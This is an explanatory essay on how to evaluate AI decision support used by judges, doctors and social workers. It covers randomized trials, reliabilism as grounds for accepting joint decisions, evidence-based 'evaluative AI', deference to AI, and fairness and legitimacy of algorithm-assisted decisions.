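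The method assumes that whether the judge sees the advice does not depend on anything about the case that also affects the decision or the outcome, unless the researchers have recorded it and can adjust for it. It also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being decided with the advice and some chance without it. Random assignment guarantees both conditions. The advice must affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision, so defendants should not know whether the judge saw it. Seeing the advice in one case must also not change the judge's decisions in others.

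The last two assumptions can fail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) points out that a risk score might lead a judge to change the conditions of release. If a high score led the judge to add monitoring, fewer released defendants might reoffend, and the judge would wrongly appear to have become better at choosing whom to release.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) questions the assumption that advice in one case leaves other decisions unchanged. A judge who sees scores in half her cases might learn which facts the scores depend on and give those facts more weight in the other half. Her decisions in the two halves would then be more alike, and a trial comparing them would miss part of the effect. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the advice to only some judges, but they then need many judges.

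The method also defines a right decision narrowly, based only on what a person would do if released. Requiring bail from someone who would reoffend with or without it counts as correct, even though the bail prevents nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that accounting for what would happen under each decision generally requires stronger assumptions.

Researchers can also use the same experiment to estimate a range for how well the AI would do alone, even though it decides no cases. They need its recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. If the judge and the AI agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements affect the comparison. If the judge released someone the AI would have detained, the outcome shows which of them was right. Among the disagreements, the outcome is unknown only when the judge detained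 someone the AI would have released. Researchers can calculate the AI's best and worst possible results by assuming first that none of these people would have reoffended and then that all of them would have.

### A trial of risk scores in bail hearings

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky's courts also use. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. The assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives separate scores for the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

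According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, only one judge took part, and that judge saw the score only in cases with even numbers. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), gives these counts:

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
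| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The recommendation influenced the judge's decisions. They differed from it in 30% of cases where the judge did not see it and 24% of cases where the judge did, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). But the judge set cash bail about equally often in both groups (25.2% and 25.6%), so seeing the recommendation changed which people had to pay bail more than it changed how many.

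The score did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, whichever of the three risks they used as the outcome. They describe the estimates as relatively precise. However, a rough calculation from the counts gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points for the total error rate, assuming that a quarter of the people with signature bonds committed a new crime. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics would narrow this somewhat. The trial therefore can't rule out that the score prevents or causes a few errors in every 100 cases.

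The evidence against letting the score decide alone is stronger. In 195 cases, the judge chose a signature bond without seeing the recommendation, while the score favoured cash bail. If 49 of these people, about a quarter, committed a new crime, the score would have set bail unnecessarily for the other 146. The judge set cash bail in only 89 cases where the score favoured a signature bond. Even if bail was unnecessary in all 89, the score would have made 57 more false positives than the judge.

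The real estimates have the same pattern. The score alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the judge, with no clear difference overall in false negatives. With new crimes as the outcome, the analysis favours the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the result is unclear, and the analysis does not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an older language model that was not used in the trial, and found that it would also have set unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

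These results are provisional. They come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. According to the notes for the research group's software on CRAN, a public archive of statistical programs, the interim data also cover only half the follow-up period and do not support substantive conclusions.

### Trials that measure final outcomes

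The bail trial measured the quality of decisions. A trial can instead measure final outcomes, or what happens to the people concerned. This is often simpler, but it can mislead if the decision causes harms that the outcome doesn't include. If a risk score led a judge to set bail for everyone, new crimes might fall, but many people would have to pay bail for no reason.

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in their trial, which found a benefit. At a US child protection agency, teams of about five social workers review reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20, which uses past records to predict how likely the authorities are to take a child into foster care within two years. Workers could ignore the tool and kept full control of the decision. The trial had a sample of 4,681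 and involved about 170 workers.

The main outcome was harm to children, measured from hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families. Researchers could therefore directly compare the groups with and without access to the tool. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower when workers had access to the tool. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change, though the most severe harm also became less common. The overall rate of investigation did not change, so the agency did not achieve this by investigating more families.

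With the tool, the workers investigated more children who later suffered harm and fewer who were in better health. They did not simply follow the score, because they investigated no more of the children with high scores than before. Their notes suggest that the tool led them to discuss information it didn't contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Measuring how often they agreed with the score would not have revealed this benefit.

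Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the score would have done alone. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it relies on modelling. The trial couldn't include a group in which decisions followed the score alone, for legal and practical reasons.

The systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes two large US studies, one of which measured patient outcomes and the other what clinicians did. Dean and colleagues studied 6,848 patients with pneumonia and found that the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support, after statistical adjustment. Manz and colleagues studied prompts that encouraged clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their care. Among 20,506 patients, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. This shows that clinicians held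 or recorded more of these conversations, but not that patients were better off.

The results from Manz and colleagues also show why raw comparisons can exaggerate an effect. The odds of a recorded conversation were about 4.4 times as high with the prompts when calculated from the two percentages, but 2.6 times as high after adjustment, so some of the rise probably had other causes.

Few trials have measured patient outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies, of which eight reported effects on clinicians and only five on patients. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe the effects on both decisions and patients as still uncertain. Evidence from hospital medicine is similarly limited. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision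 Support in Internal Medicine*, note that many models do well on old records, but researchers have tested few of them for their effect on care.

### Objections to trials

Critics often object that a trial's results hold only for the place where it was run. This objection applies especially to the bail trial, because a different judge might have used the score better or worse. The child protection trial included many more decision-makers, but they all worked for one agency. Grimon and Mills suspect that the tool helped partly because workers had information the algorithm lacked and partly because they decided in groups. An agency whose staff decide alone might see a smaller benefit. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool at another agency in 2022 and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but their trial was too small to detect effects on children.

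These are good reasons to run trials in more places and describe the working conditions in each, but not to go back to testing the model alone.

Trials also take time, and the developer may replace the model before they end. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) gives conditions under which data from an earlier trial are enough to estimate the new model's effect or put limits on it. Suppose an updated model gives the same output as the old one for 950 of every 1,000 patients. If doctors respond to those outputs as they did before, outcomes for those 950 patients should stay the same. Even if the outcome changed for all of the other 50, the overall death rate could change by at most 5 percentage points.

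That limit is too wide to be useful if the tool's benefit is only one or two points. The calculation also assumes that doctors trust the new model as much as the old one, and Chen and Oberst stress that a model's effect depends on this trust. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people's trust no longer matched the AI's reliability after it began making errors on different cases. A hospital can therefore rely on an old trial after a small update, but it needs a new one after a large change in the model or in how doctors use it.

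A different objection is that averages can hide harm. If advice prevents six errors and causes four in every 100 cases, a trial will show only that there were two fewer errors. No trial can identify the four people harmed, because each person receives only one decision, but researchers can compare groups. In the child protection trial, gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large when workers had the tool, but these changes were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or fewer than 200, so the trial couldn't have detected moderate harm to them. Researchers who want to detect harm to a small group need to include enough of its members, for example by running the trial for longer or in more places.

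The most serious objection to randomized trials is ethical, since it can seem wrong to let chance determine whether a defendant faces a risk score or whether a child's case gets the best available help. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether a tool helps before a randomized trial has tested it. Of two carefully designed scores, the one used in child protection produced a measurable benefit, but the one used in the Wisconsin court did not. An agency that gives an untested tool to everyone is also experimenting on people, but will find it harder to learn from the results.

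This reply is convincing when there is real doubt about the tool's effect, but not when good evidence already shows that it saves lives. It also doesn't settle the question of consent. Families that the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they can't agree to take part. In a trial of a bail score, defendants shouldn't know whether the judge saw the score. The court can still announce the trial publicly and have an independent board monitor it for harm, since neither step reveals what the judge saw in a particular case.

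If an institution can't randomise, Ben-Michael and colleagues' method works with ordinary records, provided they include everything that affected both who received the advice and how the case turned out. This is a strong assumption. If doctors consult the AI mainly when they are worried about a patient, and nobody records the worry, the AI will appear to make outcomes worse.

### Introducing support so that its effect is measurable

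The design rule is to introduce support in a way that lets the institution measure its effect. This is much easier at the start, because once everyone has the tool, there is nobody without it to compare them with.

A court or hospital that can't install a tool everywhere at once can choose the order at random. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a planned trial of this kind, called a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which groups of patients move from usual care to the new system at different times until every group has it. The main outcome is how many patients have a cardiac arrest in hospital. The researchers will also record what staff do after an alert, such as moving a patient to intensive care earlier, which could help explain why the system works or fails. Because more patients are on the system later in the trial, the analysis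 has to separate the system's effect from other changes over time.

The institution should save the AI's recommendation in every case, even when nobody sees it, because otherwise it can't estimate how the AI would have done alone. It should also record whether people opened the advice, what they decided and what happened afterwards. Before looking at the results, it should choose the outcome and decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The trial also needs to last long enough to show whether the effect changes with repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends measures and trial designs for this.

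A small trial may not be worth running. With error patterns like those in the bail trial, a court would need more than 10,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of three errors per 100. Few courts could run a trial that large alone, so courts that plan to adopt the same score should run one together.

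## Justified acceptance and the person's own reasoning

A trial can show that a hospital's doctors make better decisions with an AI than without it. A patient diagnosed by one of those doctors still has to decide whether to accept the diagnosis, even though she didn't see how the doctor used the AI's output and can't check the result. The doctor has to ask whether she still has good reasons of her own for what she decides. These two questions call for different standards, and a system can meet one standard but fail the other.

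### When a patient may accept the decision

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of *process reliabilism* offers one answer to the patient's problem. It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. In an example from *Grounds for trust* (2019), Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer, even if he doesn't know why counting works.

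*Computational reliabilism* extends this theory to simulations, algorithms and AI. On this view, someone is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. The theory is useful for software that nobody can fully inspect, because reliability can have sources other than inspection. *Beyond transparency* (2025) compares such software to a microscope, whose reliability comes from working properly, from users who know the right methods, and from other people validating what those users observe.

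Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to the human-AI system. By their definition, a third party such as a patient, manager or regulator is justified in believing that a joint decision is adequate if and only if it came from a reliable interaction between a person and an AI. The interaction is a repeatable process with a fixed task, protocol and AI, though different qualified people may carry it out. For predictions, "adequate" mainly means accurate. In high-stakes work, adequacy also requires handling uncertainty carefully and using the system only as intended.

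A system can therefore be reliable even if its AI is not, for example because staff know the AI is weak and send doubtful cases for a second review. A system with a good AI can also be unreliable if the user is untrained. The definition sets no minimum level of reliability. The clinic's doctor and AI are right in 77% of cases, which might be enough for a harmless referral but not for major surgery.

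### Evidence of reliability

Patients can't measure reliability themselves, so they depend on what computational reliabilism calls *reliability indicators*. Ferrario and colleagues sort these into three families:

| Family | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well do the person and the AI do together? | Errors they correct, stability over time, accuracy for different groups |
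| Standards of the field | Is this a sound way to answer the question? | A suitable target, tests on outside data, rules for when not to use the AI |
| Institutional practice | Does the institution keep the process working? | Training, records of overrides, incident reports, notice of updates |

Past complementarity belongs to the first family. It is strong evidence of reliability, because it suggests the person or the AI alone would have been less reliable. But it isn't necessary for reliability, since nobody can outperform a perfect AI, and a doctor who follows one still makes reliable decisions. It isn't sufficient either, because a bad doctor and a bad AI can be complementary and still be wrong half the time.

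A forensic example shows how a system can be reliable with little complementarity. A laboratory compares short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. Its software estimates how strongly a recording supports the claim that the two voices are the same person's, but only under conditions where it has proved reliable, such as a minimum recording length and no heavy disguise. Clarice, a certified examiner, checks the recording quality and documents her own assessment for the court. She and the software usually agree, and together they do only slightly better than the better of the two alone.

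Each extra round of comparison takes Clarice's time and has to withstand cross-examination, so the net complementarity gain can easily be negative. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a judge can still have good reason to accept the laboratory's results, mainly because of its institutional practices, including peer review, proficiency tests, version control and rules for when to give no answer.

This is convincing only because Clarice and the software are each already accurate. A laboratory could follow all these procedures and still use a method that doesn't work. Such procedures can keep a method reliable once tests have shown that it is, but they can't replace the tests.

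The reverse case is Jack, a mathematics student who does exercises with a free language model that often makes mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations and checks them against his textbook, and he and the model regularly correct each other. His friend Lloyd forgot to do the homework and wants to use Jack's answers. Ferrario and colleagues think that Jack's record gives Lloyd some reason to accept them, but they rate the reliability of the process as low because nobody has validated or endorsed it. Yet if Jack's answers are nearly always right, the process is reliable whether or not anyone endorses it, although Lloyd lacks evidence that it is.

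Ferrario and colleagues turn the indicators into a checklist of 14 items that a developer or institution should report. In condensed form, these are:

- the intended use, the cases that fall outside it, and when staff must refer a case to someone else
- the protocol, including how people settle disagreements with the AI
- who may use the system, and their training
- the losses of the person, the AI and the two together, overall and for relevant groups
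- the size and stability of any complementarity, and what it costs
- how staff handle uncertain predictions
- why the target, the data and the chosen definition of fairness suit the decision
- how the institution monitors results, handles updates, audits fairness and assigns responsibility.

A patient or regulator who had all this would know far more than someone who knew only the model's accuracy. But the checklist has no pass mark, and the theory has no general rule for weighing one indicator against another, so two regulators could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

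### Which record applies to this patient?

An old objection to reliabilism, the *generality problem*, is that the reliability of a process depends on how we describe it. Suppose a patient at the clinic looks atypical for her condition, and the doctor and the AI disagreed about her. With the figures used earlier for the doctor who followed the AI equally often for both kinds of patient, three descriptions fit her case:

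| Description of the process | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| The doctor decides with the AI's help | 770 of 1,000 (77%) |
| The doctor decides after disagreeing with the AI | 230 of 400 (58%) |
| The doctor decides about an atypical patient after disagreeing with the AI | 90 of 200 (45%) |

She seems justified in accepting the decision on the first description but not on the third. If we kept adding details until the description fitted only her, the process would be 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether this one decision was right.

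Ferrario and colleagues cite published replies to the classic criticisms of reliabilism but don't develop one. Their definition fixes the task, the protocol and the AI, but these are the same in every row, so it doesn't settle the matter here. A sensible practical rule is to use the narrowest description that the clinic can recognise at the time and has enough past cases for. Under this rule, the figure for this patient is 45%, and she should ask for a second opinion. Clinics should therefore report separately how often they are right when the doctor and the AI disagree.

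A second objection is that a good record doesn't explain a particular decision. If a process is right 90% of the time, a patient still doesn't know why it reached the decision in her case or whether that decision is one of the 10% that are wrong. Alvarado (2026), whom Ferrario and colleagues discuss, argues that a system's internal workings matter and that failures are hard to diagnose from outside. They reply that knowledge of those workings is one of several kinds of evidence and often optional, and that monitoring can catch failures over time.

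This reply works as long as nothing suggests that the case is unusual. We accept many things because of a good track record alone, including what scientists see through microscopes. But knowing the basis of a decision can reveal that the track record doesn't apply. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that uses a patient's history of medication purchases to predict whether someone who asks for opioids might be addicted to them. The history can include painkillers bought for a pet. A patient has to know this, not just how accurate the system is, to explain why her score is misleading.

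### What the decision-maker needs

The patient can accept a reliable decision without understanding it, but the doctor is supposed to have reasons for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes six criteria for support that helps people reason. A good tool should help the decision-maker to

- find the options and discard unrealistic ones
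- identify the possible outcomes of each option
- judge which outcomes are most likely
- see how each option would benefit or harm the people affected
- make trade-offs between the options
- understand how the tool works and when it fails.

In Miller's assessment, a tool that only recommends an answer meets none of these fully. Explaining the recommendation helps the user understand the tool but still focuses on the recommended answer, so a doctor who doubts that answer gets little help with the alternatives.

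Miller contrasts two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies the advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most decision support is like Bluster, and Miller wants more of it to be like Prudence. He calls Prudence's approach *evaluative AI*, or hypothesis-driven support.

His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which can belong to seven categories. The tool highlights three that are reasonably likely, without recommending any of them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

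The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. They usually start with a few likely explanations, then look for evidence for or against each one. Miller cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it.

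Miller recommends the approach for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to think about. It requires more effort than accepting a recommendation, and he acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He also judges that it fails the fourth criterion, because it doesn't help anyone work out how the options would affect people.

### Two experiments with evidence instead of advice

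Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 online participants, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The tool measured evidence by its *weight*:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

Here *h* is a hypothesis, such as a high price, and *x* is a fact about the house. A fact with a positive weight supports the hypothesis, and one with a negative weight counts against it. If the facts are independent of each other among houses at the same price level, their weights can be added.

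The fraction is the likelihood ratio from the earlier disease example, where a ratio of 20 gives each positive result a weight of about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). The log odds of disease start at −4.6, so one positive result leaves the disease unlikely and two make it likely. A doctor who saw only the weight of one result would see strong evidence for a disease with a probability of 17%. The researchers avoided this problem by balancing their data so that all three price levels were equally common. A clinic would also have to show doctors how common each disease is.

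One group of participants saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price level it referred to. The third group saw the evidence about all three price levels but no recommendation. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between people's stated confidence and the outcome, so a lower score is better.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence without the recommendation | Evidence about every price level |
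|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The third group did best and took no longer than the others. Its over-reliance was 21 percentage points lower than the first group's, and its under-reliance was only 7 points higher. Evidence about every option therefore seems to have made people follow the AI less and also helped them tell good answers from bad.

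However, the researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, so people had unusually much to gain from following it less. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the recommendation would lead to more right answers once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The evidence could also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up of 95 people, everyone who saw the evidence for all three price levels misjudged one expensive house, because all the evidence favoured a medium price.

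*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In this preregistered experiment, 375 online participants in Germany used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four people had an income above the median. The AI alone had a Brier score of 0.178.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
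| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group came closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average score, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each participant made only four estimates, so the averages are imprecise. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample (75%), which is close to the 76% at which Le and colleagues' participants would have lost their advantage. This might partly explain the different results, though the tasks and displays also differed.

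In the experiment, only 63% of the participants who could request evidence did so every time. When participants explained their decisions, those without an AI mentioned 3.1 personal characteristics on average, while the groups with an AI averaged between 1.6 and 2.0. Kornowicz suggests that people left some of the thinking to the AI, even when it gave no recommendation.

Miller intended the approach for experts making important decisions, but neither experiment tested that use. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that could be used in such a test, which shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. Until researchers test such tools with doctors, hospitals have little basis for assuming that showing evidence works better than giving a recommendation.

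### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If a tool gives a recommendation, the doctor has to decide how much her own reasons should still count. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines *AI preemptionism*, the view that they shouldn't count at all once the AI is a recognised authority, meaning that it is in a much better position than she is to get the answer right. This view rests on the AI's track record. If the AI is right more often than the doctor, mixing her own reasons with its verdict seems likely to lower her accuracy.

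On the clinic's figures, the real doctor would get more decisions right by always following the AI, so this argument works for her, and she would do better to give up her own reasons. But the ideal doctor, who overrules the AI only for atypical patients, does better than the AI alone. Whether doctors should give up their own reasons therefore depends on how well they can recognise the AI's mistakes.

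Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. An AI can miss something the doctor knows, but its success may lead her to assume it has taken everything into account. People who get most of their information through AI may also find it hard to notice when the AI has become untrustworthy. Finally, if a doctor drops her own reasons and the AI gives none, she has a conclusion but no understanding of why it might be true.

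He proposes that the AI's verdict should be one reason among others, though a weighty one. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has been validated
- there is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

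Otherwise, the user should defer. In ordinary cases this rule has the same result as preemptionism, and the difference lies in the exceptions.

The fourth exception is the most useful and the hardest to apply. In the disease example, the doctor was right to combine her examination with the AI's reading when the two were independent, but not when the reading only copied her examination. Lange's rule works in both situations, but only if the doctor knows what information the AI used. Designers should therefore show this information on the screen.

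In *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, Hirmiz (2024) objects to treating medical AI as an authority. Hirmiz argues that these systems are not a clinician's superiors, inferiors or peers, and puts them in a separate category of "epistemic nudges". The term suggests that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should look at the case again. That is reasonable advice, but if she still disagrees, she needs to know the AI's record in similar cases to decide how much weight to give it, whatever category it belongs to.

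### Competence and values

Buijsman and colleagues connect these questions to autonomy, which they understand as governing one's own actions. A person can be autonomous in one area of skill and not in another. Autonomy in an area requires competence (the ability to make informed judgments) and authenticity (basing those judgments on one's own values).

They argue that AI threatens competence because it rarely gives a warning when it fails. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has moved or breathed during an MRI scan, which makes the image unreliable. But an AI's wrong answers can look exactly like its right ones, so the user doesn't know when to stop and think. Competence can also decline over the years as people lose practice.

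Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses don't matter. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may still achieve more with an AI. They are more concerned about people who lose control over their decisions or values.

The argument about values relies on experiments in which AI influenced people without their noticing. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), participants wrote about social media with a language model biased for or against it. Their opinions afterwards tended to match the model's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't. Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors after they lost access to it.

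These effects are worrying, but both studies measured them soon after people had used the AI. The second study also concerned errors, not values. Buijsman and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that years of decision support could gradually change a doctor's professional values.

They recommend two main design changes. The first is to give people specific reasons for doubt, such as a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data, or that a NarxCare record includes a vet's prescription. The second is to give the person and the AI separate tasks, so the person isn't merely checking the AI's work. In a breast screening study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), a radiologist and an AI each examined the images independently, and the patient had further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and the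 radiologist kept practising the whole task.

In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, a reply to a proposal for better displays of uncertainty, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) question whether such displays and better-informed users are enough. They argue that the role given to the AI also matters. For example, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises risk losing their licences, so a doctor may see that its score is wrong and still not dare to overrule it.

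### The doctor who always agrees

Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis for 990 of every 1,000 patients. One doctor approves every diagnosis without thinking, so she is right 990 times. A second doctor examines the evidence for and against each possibility and overrules the AI when her own reasons seem stronger. She corrects 4 of its 10 errors but replaces 20 of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones, so she is right 974 times.

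The first doctor's patients have better reason to accept their diagnoses, because the diagnoses come from a more reliable process. But she couldn't tell them what other conditions she had considered or what evidence counted against the diagnosis, because she hadn't considered either. By Miller's standard, only the second doctor has made a decision. Lange's rule would let the first doctor defer in most cases, but would also require her to watch for exceptions, which she doesn't do.

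Her lack of reasoning could eventually harm patients too. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the AI's accuracy falls to 85%. The first doctor will keep approving its diagnoses, while the second might notice the drop. The reliability of the process therefore depends on having people who can still judge cases for themselves, but not every doctor has to do so every time.

The hospital could let its doctors defer in most cases and have them diagnose a random 50 of every 1,000 patients before they see the AI's answer. It would later check both diagnoses against the patient's confirmed condition. Among those 50 patients, the AI would usually make no more than one or two errors with the old scanner and would average seven or eight with the new one, so the hospital would probably notice the change. In the other 950 cases, the doctors would still approve diagnoses without reasons of their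 own. Someone who values professional judgment for its own sake will see this as a loss. But if doctors exercised that judgment in every case, as the second doctor does, 16 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong diagnosis, and few of those patients would think the doctor's better reasoning justified the error.

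## Fairness, legitimacy and responsibility

A hospital that prefers the more accurate doctor is trying to get the most decisions right across all its patients. A patient who gets a wrong decision may not accept that as a justification. On one view, an institution that makes decisions about people is accountable to each of them, however well its system performs on average. It must be able to show that its errors don't fall mainly on one group, that it has the right to use this method, and that somebody is responsible for the result.

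Suppose that an agency makes 1,000 decisions about benefits, and that introducing an AI changes its results like this:

| | People | Right decisions before | Right decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 640 (80%) | 688 (86%) |
| Smaller group | 200 | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 828 |

A trial that measured only the total would show 28 more correct decisions. But the smaller group now gets 20 more wrong ones, and its error rate is more than twice the larger group's. Its members can reasonably ask why they should accept more errors so that other people get fewer, especially if they have no other agency to apply to.

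Going back to the old system would give the smaller group 20 more right decisions but the larger group 48 fewer. The agency could instead use the AI only for the larger group. It would then make 848 right decisions, more than under either system. The law might forbid this if race or sex defined the groups, but probably not if they were applicants for two kinds of benefit. Looking at each group's results separately can therefore lead to more right decisions overall as well as fairer treatment.

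### Fair advice and unequal decisions

Developers usually check whether the model is fair. One common criterion is *equality of opportunity*, which requires that people who deserve a favourable decision have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a bank, these might be the applicants who would repay a loan. But a model can meet this criterion and still make the bank's decisions less equal, because loan officers choose when to follow it.

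Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) analyse this problem mathematically in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*. The figures below, invented to illustrate their argument, show the percentage of deserving applicants who get a loan.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer alone | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| First AI, followed for everyone | 80 | 80 | 0 |
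| First AI, followed only for group B | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Second AI, followed for everyone | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Second AI, followed only for group B | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Second AI, followed only for group A | 65 | 70 | 5 |

Both AIs are perfectly fair by themselves. Yet an officer who follows the first one only for group B doubles the gap, while no pattern of following the second one can make the gap larger than it was. Ge and colleagues call a model like the second *compliance-robustly fair*. They prove that a model has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

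- The gap in its own recommendations is no larger than the gap in the officer's unaided decisions.
- For every kind of applicant, it favours the worse-off group at least as often as the officer does.
- For every kind of applicant, it favours the better-off group no more often than the officer does.

This protection can leave deserving applicants in group B worse off with the second AI than with the officer alone. The first AI doesn't lower any deserving applicant's chance of a loan, even when it doubles the gap. A bank that cares more about how many deserving people get loans than about the gap could reasonably choose the first. The standard is also useless if the officer is already perfectly fair, because then only an exact copy of the officer meets it.

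Ge and colleagues also show that it can be impossible for a model to be fair by itself, compliance-robustly fair and more accurate than the officer all at once. They suggest that developers may do better to give up the model's fairness by itself, since applicants receive the joint decision. In a simulation with criminal sentencing data from Virginia, a compliance-robust model did well on both accuracy and fairness across 170 judges. How real judges would respond to such a model is still unknown.

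### One recommendation, different judges

Kentucky's bail courts provide a real case of selective overriding. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the risk score they used from 2011 to 2013, which gave points for factors such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Judges learned only whether a defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk.

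*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to isolate the effect of the recommendation, since judges had the same predictions before and after. It compared how decisions shifted for these defendants with how they shifted for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The data covered about 142,000 cases.

The recommendation raised the share of defendants who got lenient bail (no money bail) by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with the same scores about equally. Afterwards, Black defendants overall were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants were more likely to have high scores.

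Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from variation between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge's own response to the recommendation, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded, on average, 4.1 points less. So even if every judge in the state treated Black and white defendants alike, the courts together would still produce a racial gap, and an audit that looked for bias in one judge at a time would miss it.

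Black defendants still got lenient bail more often than before the law, so the recommendation helped them in absolute terms. Albright also measured leniency, not whether each decision was right, so her results don't show which judges used the recommendation better. But one reason for introducing such tools is to make treatment more uniform, and this one made it less uniform.

### Whether an institution may use the method at all

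In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that *legitimacy*, or whether an institution should be deciding in this way at all, comes before questions about how a system treats different groups. Equal treatment would not satisfy someone who objects to the practice itself. If a government uses facial analysis to oppress people, making it equally accurate for every race is no remedy. They warn that a debate about group differences can even help an unjust institution, because many firms find it fairly easy to equalise their results without addressing the objection to legitimacy.

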